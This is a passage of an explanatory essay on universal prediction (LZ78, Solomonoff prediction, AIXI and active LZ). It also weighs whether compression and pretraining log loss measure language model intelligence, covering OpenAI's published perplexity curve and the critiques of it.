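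The difference is most extreme on the counting sequence 0, 1, 00, 01, ..., which no finite-state encoder can compress. Solomonoff prediction's total loss on the infinite sequence is at most the length of a short program that prints it, perhaps a few hundred bits. LZ78's predictor loses about 1.04 million bits on the first million symbols, slightly more than if it had given each symbol probability 1/2.

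No program can compute Solomonoff prediction, since no program can compute K. LZ78 runs in time proportional to the length of the data. Its class of sources also includes some that are outside Solomonoff's, because a stationary ergodic source can have probabilities that no program computes. One example is a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number.

Solomonoff prediction nevertheless reaches the entropy rate of every stationary ergodic source, computable or not, as LZ78 does. LZ78's predictor is computable, so it is one of the hypotheses that Solomonoff prediction averages over. If the shortest program for it has K(LZ) bits, then on every sequence the total log loss of Solomonoff prediction is at most LZ78's plus K(LZ). If that program is 10,000 bits long, the extra loss after a million symbols is at most 0.01 bits per symbol, and this bound tends to zero as the sequence grows.

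The same link holds for the predicted probabilities. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gives a general bound for such mixtures. The average squared error of the mixture's probabilities tends to zero if at least one hypothesis in the mixture has a divergence from the true source (its expected excess log loss) that grows more slowly than n. Sagan and colleagues state that LZ78's predictor meets this condition for every stationary source. When the source is computable, a stronger bound holds: the expected total of the squared errors is at most K(μ) ln 2, so the error at each step tends to zero with probability 1. This is consistent with Bailey, because almost every labelling of the ladder is uncomputable.

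Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* showed that a short, computable algorithm cannot come close to Solomonoff's generality. For any computable predictor, we can define a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor that fails on it. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself, though a simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. LZ78 is a short program, so it must fail on some simple sequences, including the counting sequence.

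### From prediction to action

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, combines Solomonoff prediction with planning. At each step it considers every course of action up to some horizon, predicts the resulting observations and rewards with a mixture over all computable environments, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Like Solomonoff prediction, it is uncomputable.

Guarantees about prediction do not automatically carry over to action, because an agent's choices determine which data it sees. Suppose an agent always pulls the left of two levers, which pays out half the time. Its log loss in predicting that lever may be as low as possible, yet it never learns that the right lever always pays. To learn this, it has to explore, which means taking actions that do not look best at the moment.

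Exploration can also do permanent damage. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lead to rooms without exits, one with a reward at every step and the other with none. If the agent doesn't know which room is which, it can't be sure of a good outcome, and it can't use what it learns from a wrong choice. A compressor never faces this problem, because the way it codes one symbol of a file doesn't change the next.

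*Universal Reinforcement Learning* (Farias, Moallemi and colleagues, 2007) extended LZ78 to this setting with an algorithm called active LZ. It cuts the history of observations and actions into phrases and stores them in a tree. For each context in the tree and each possible action, it estimates the probabilities of the next observation from counts, much as LZ78's predictor does. It also estimates the cost from that point on. When a phrase ends, the algorithm works backwards along it and updates both sets of estimates.

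In a familiar context, active LZ usually takes the action with the lowest estimated immediate and future cost, but with a small probability it picks an action at random. This probability falls to zero slowly enough that the algorithm keeps testing the alternatives. In a new context, it always picks at random.

Farias and colleagues proved that the average loss converges to the optimum with probability 1. The proof assumes that the next observation depends only on the last K observations and actions, although the algorithm need not know K. It also assumes that the best achievable average loss is the same from every starting point, which excludes the example of the two doors. LZ78 needs neither assumption for compression, where the next symbol may depend on the entire past. Convergence is slow. The share of suboptimal actions after T steps shrinks like (1/log T)^c for some c below 1. If c were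 1/2, halving that share would require raising T to the fourth power.

"Universal Reinforcement Learning" tests active LZ on rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always repeats rock after beating scissors with it, and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then play paper once and start over. This wins an average of 0.25 points per game.

Good prediction alone does not lead to this strategy. While the opponent is playing at random, all three moves have the same expected immediate result, and scissors is better only because losing with it makes the next game a certain win. A player with perfect forecasts who considers only the immediate result and breaks ties at random would average 0.1 points. In the experiment, an LZ-based predictor that played the best immediate response improved a little, then stopped improving well below the optimum.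 Active LZ kept improving but took a very long time to approach the optimum.

An approximation of AIXI learned the same game much faster. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) replaced the mixture over all programs with context-tree weighting, which efficiently averages over all tree-shaped models up to a fixed memory length and gives small trees more weight. Their agent plans by simulating thousands of possible futures before each move. It played optimally within a million rounds, whereas active LZ was still suboptimal after a hundred million, according to its published results. In their longer paper, Veness and colleagues ran active LZ themselves and reproduced those results. An improved version of their agent came close to optimal play within about 10,000 rounds, and it matched or beat active LZ in every game and maze on which they could compare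 the two.

They explain that both methods must estimate separate probabilities for many contexts, but context-tree weighting relies mainly on models that have already seen enough data. Active LZ starts from scratch in each new context, as LZ78's predictor does when it returns to 1/2. The AIXI approximation also separates planning from learning, so it can choose well as soon as its predictions are good, while active LZ has to build up cost estimates throughout its tree. The comparison is by rounds of experience, not computing time, which favours the AIXI approximation because its simulations took 2.5 seconds per move in the improved version, while active LZ only looks up its stored estimates.

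The approximation also gives up most of AIXI's generality. It performs poorly when the environment requires more memory than its trees allow, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the approximation to handle real images or sound. It also needs an added rule for exploration, because the planning that would make AIXI explore automatically takes too much computation. Their theoretical argument that the agent eventually acts optimally covers stationary, ergodic environments with finite memory, and they acknowledge that it is not completely rigorous.

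## What does compression show about the intelligence of language models?

### From log loss to intelligence

Several prominent AI researchers regard compression as a measure of a language model's intelligence, or even as its source. The argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, minimises log loss on a very large body of text.
2. The total log loss on a text is the length of the file that an arithmetic coder would produce from the model's probabilities.
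3. To shorten that file, the model has to capture more of the structure in the text.
4. Capturing this structure is intelligence, or at least produces it.

Pretraining is designed to minimise log loss, which is mathematically equal to code length. Tommy He (2026) notes in *tufazip* that doubling the probability assigned to the token that occurs saves one bit.

Mathematics only partly explains the link between short codes and structure. A model's average log loss is the entropy rate of the source plus a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, so a lower loss means better probabilities on average. Spelling, grammar, facts and logic all make text more predictable, but mathematics doesn't determine which of them a model will learn. Whether learning them amounts to intelligence is an empirical question that also depends partly on what "intelligence" means.

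In a well-known example from 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. A model that has followed the plot can predict the name, but this has little effect on the average code length. With ten suspects, raising the culprit's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 saves about 3 bits, which a model could also save by predicting commas slightly better. Encoding the whole novel takes several hundred thousand bits.

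### Shannon or Solomonoff?

Matt Mahoney, who runs the Large Text Compression Benchmark, linked compression to intelligence through conversation. A machine that knew the true probabilities of human dialogue could answer any question by choosing replies in proportion to their probability, and a judge could not tell it from a person. This argument depends only on Shannon's link between probabilities and code lengths. Mahoney relied on Marcus Hutter's work on AIXI for his broader claim that compression is equivalent to general intelligence.

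Hutter's own version builds on Solomonoff's work. With Shane Legg, he defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and his theoretical agent, AIXI, predicts its environment with a mixture that favours short programs. In 2006 he launched the Hutter Prize, which pays for improvements in the lossless compression of Wikipedia text. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of the text, but the combined size of the compressed file and its decoder is an upper bound, which each new record lowers.

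Sutskever also used Kolmogorov complexity, in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, to try to explain why training on unlabelled data helps with other tasks. If a compressor needs fewer bits for two datasets together than for the two separately, it has found structure that they share, and what it learned from one helps with the other. He treated the training of a neural network as a limited but practical search for short programs. Weights & Biases reports that the OpenAI team behind GPT-4.5 also described pretraining as compression, and links this view to Solomonoff.

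Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, describes pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as "training a compressor" or, equivalently, a predictor, and links the equivalence to Shannon's source coding theorem. That theorem gives the best achievable rate for a source, but it is the Kraft inequality and arithmetic coding that let us convert between a particular model's predictions and a code.

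These four arguments are all about the value of a good model, so none of them depends on the Ziv–Lempel theorem, which shows that a code can approach the entropy rate without a model of the source.

### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, combined existing language models with arithmetic coding. The largest, DeepMind's Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of their original size, compared with 32.3 per cent for gzip, a common program that uses DEFLATE. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it also compressed images and speech more than formats designed for them. It reduced image patches to 43.4 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG, and speech recordings to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for FLAC.

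These figures leave out the model, which the decoder also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 billion bytes, 140 times the size of the uncompressed Wikipedia file. It would have to compress nearly 600 billion bytes of similar text before its savings over gzip equaled its own size. Memorization may also explain part of the Wikipedia result, since Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. The results for images and sound are better evidence of general ability, because the model had to pick up most of the patterns from the data it was compressing.

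Mahoney's benchmark deals with both problems by including the decoder and everything it needs in the compressed size, so any stored knowledge adds to the total. In September 2026 Tommy He's program tufazip took second place by compressing the billion-byte Wikipedia file to 105,388,353 bytes with the decoder included, or 0.84 bits per byte.

Tufazip predicts the text with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The network has 163 million parameters, which at two bytes each would take up 326 million bytes, three times the size of the entire result. Tommy He avoided storing them by having the network learn during compression. It starts from a smaller network, which he trained beforehand and reduced to 4.33 million bytes, and adjusts its parameters as it works through the file. The decoder starts from the same small network and repeats the same adjustments, much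 as LZ78's decoder rebuilds the dictionary.

Tufazip is therefore a closer analogue of a universal code than Chinchilla is, although pretraining gives it some knowledge that LZ78 lacks. A universal code has to learn about the source from the data it compresses. A model with frozen parameters can adapt only through its context window, the limited stretch of recent text it can use. If the source differs from the model's training data, it may never fully adapt.

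The two results also measure different things. Tufazip's output includes the extra bits from every poor prediction it made while learning, so slow learning makes the file larger. A frozen model's log loss measures only how well it predicts after training, whether it trained on a billion words or ten trillion.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) tested whether language models that compress text better also do better at other tasks. The study compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and measured compression on recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen. In each area, average scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. This doesn't show that better compression caused the higher scores, since larger models with more training tend to do better at both.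 The study also predates reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to later training.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed the measure as a basis for safety standards shared between companies. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

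Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives each token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). One unit is about 1.44 bits. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent and the ideal compressed file shrank by 23 per cent.

Most of the fall in log-perplexity since GPT-4 is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

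The acceleration may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the curve shows a delay followed by catching up, which alone would not make the next two years as fast.

The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI used a small held-out set from its own codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because newer models train more heavily on code. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose two models both compress a passage to 300 bits, but one cuts it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a loss of 1.2 bits per token and the second 1.5, although they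 predict the passage equally well.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides evidence on the code problem. He tested 19 models with publicly available parameters on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all of it newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences in tokenizers. Results on the three kinds of data correlated strongly, and his conclusions hardly depended on which he used. This makes it less likely that the choice of code explains the whole curve, though Ivanov did not test OpenAI's own models.

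Pachocki himself also raised the problem that nobody knows the entropy rate of the source. That rate is the lower limit for compression, and only the excess above it measures what a model still has to learn. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 71 per cent of the excess if the entropy rate of OpenAI's test data were 0.70 in the same units, but only 25 per cent if it were 0.30.

### The same loss with different abilities

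Pretraining loss can stay almost level while a company's models become far more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same log-perplexity despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

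Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same objection with capability scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains models to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

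| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best compressor of the four but only the third most capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound.

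*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns probability zero to every text that contains a Z, so its log loss is infinite. It could still be extremely capable, because it can express almost anything without the letter.

Ivanov estimated how much models improve for reasons other than pretraining loss. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a reasoning model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its log-perplexity before post-training. Among models with the same log-perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points per year. The best open models improved 13.3 points per year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52 per cent as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). The sample covers only 18 months, and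 Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

Pachocki replies that the other methods mostly use intelligence that pretraining has already created. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it. This view fits the figures for GPT-4o and o3 if o3's additional training drew out abilities already latent in a similar base model. But it also weakens the claim that compression is intelligence, because if equally good compressors can score 127 or 149, compression is at most one part of what the benchmarks measure.

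Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but a range of losses does not identify them. Sutskever's example of the detective novel helps explain why they are hard to predict. An important ability may affect only a few tokens in a long text, so gaining it hardly changes the average loss.

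### What the theorem adds

In the limit, LZ78 compresses a stationary ergodic source as well as a predictor that knows the true probabilities, but nobody calls LZ78 intelligent. Reaching the entropy rate in the limit therefore doesn't distinguish a language model from a simple compressor.

A language model with frozen parameters and a limited context window is a finite-state predictor with an enormous number of states. The individual-sequence theorem therefore implies that, on any infinite text, LZ78's predictor will eventually do at least as well as the best such model.

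LZ78 may need an extremely long text to catch up with the language model. Suppose the model uses the last thousand characters, or 8,000 bits. The bound in the proof then allows LZ78 a disadvantage of about 8,000/log n bits per binary symbol. Reducing this to 0.1 bits requires a text of about 2^80,000 bits, far more than the universe could store. Even then, 0.1 bits per binary symbol is 0.8 bits per character, nearly as much as tufazip's entire output. LZ78 may do better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

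In practice, the compressors differ in how well they use limited data and how much information they start with. Gzip compresses a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 323 million, and tufazip compresses the same file to 105 million. Tufazip can apply what it learns from one phrase to others with similar meanings, while LZ78 has to store each phrase separately. Chinchilla does better still, but only because its training on far more text is not counted in the result.

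François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. By that standard LZ78 is unintelligent because it learns so slowly, even though it compresses optimally in the limit. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its replies. It would talk like a person, but Block denied that it would be intelligent. LZ78 with an extremely large dictionary would resemble Block's machine. Anyone who accepts Mahoney's conversational test without further conditions would have to call both intelligent.

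### Is text stationary and ergodic?

Real text does not obviously meet the theorem's assumptions. Language changes over time, so the source is not strictly stationary. The statistics shift abruptly even within the benchmark's Wikipedia file, where ordinary articles give way to long runs of nearly identical entries on American towns that a program generated from census data.

Ergodicity is doubtful too, because the word "whale" will always be more common in a book about whales than in English as a whole. The choice of topic works like the choice between the fair coin and the two-headed one. Treating all writing as a single endless sequence in which topics come and go avoids this problem, but no finite collection of text can confirm that idealisation.

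Dębowski (2018), in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, hypothesized that natural language is perigraphic, meaning that the number of independent facts a reader can infer from a text grows like a power of its length, so there is always more to learn. He proved that this number must be roughly smaller than the number of distinct word-like strings that a certain compression algorithm finds in the text. In Shakespeare's plays, the number of such strings grew approximately as a power of the length, unlike in Markov processes. This is compatible with his hypothesis but does not prove it, since the number of strings is only an upper limit on the number of facts.

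If Dębowski is right, a compressor that starts with no knowledge must keep using extra bits to learn new facts, and the total number of these bits never levels off. A pretrained model already contains many of the facts, so it saves those bits from the first page. An entropy rate could still exist, but it would reveal little about this advantage.

LZ78's guarantee against finite-state encoders survives these doubts, because it makes no assumption about a source.

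### Compression and understanding

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin has argued that comprehension is compression, since a theory is useful only if it is shorter than the data it explains. Kepler's laws, for example, replaced long tables of planetary positions with a few numbers for each planet, and they also described the orbit of Uranus, which astronomers discovered more than a century later.

A short record alone is not evidence of understanding. Shorthand shortens a record by using quick strokes for common sounds and words, so a stenographer can take down a lecture on quantum physics without understanding it or being able to answer questions about it.

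Defenders of the compression view can reply that shorthand does not compress very well. Meaning affects which words come next, so a code that ignores meaning must stay above the entropy rate. A program has to use regularities beyond repeated strings to get from gzip's 323 million bytes to tufazip's 105 million.

This reply shows that very good compression of text requires sensitivity to meaning, but not that it requires anything like Kepler's laws. A model might reach the same loss with a few general rules or with a vast number of narrow ones, and we could not tell which from the length of the code. Kenneth Stanley and colleagues, whose work Tommy He discusses, argue that the way a system organises its knowledge may affect how well it generalises and keeps learning. If so, two models with the same log loss could perform very differently on problems unlike their training text.
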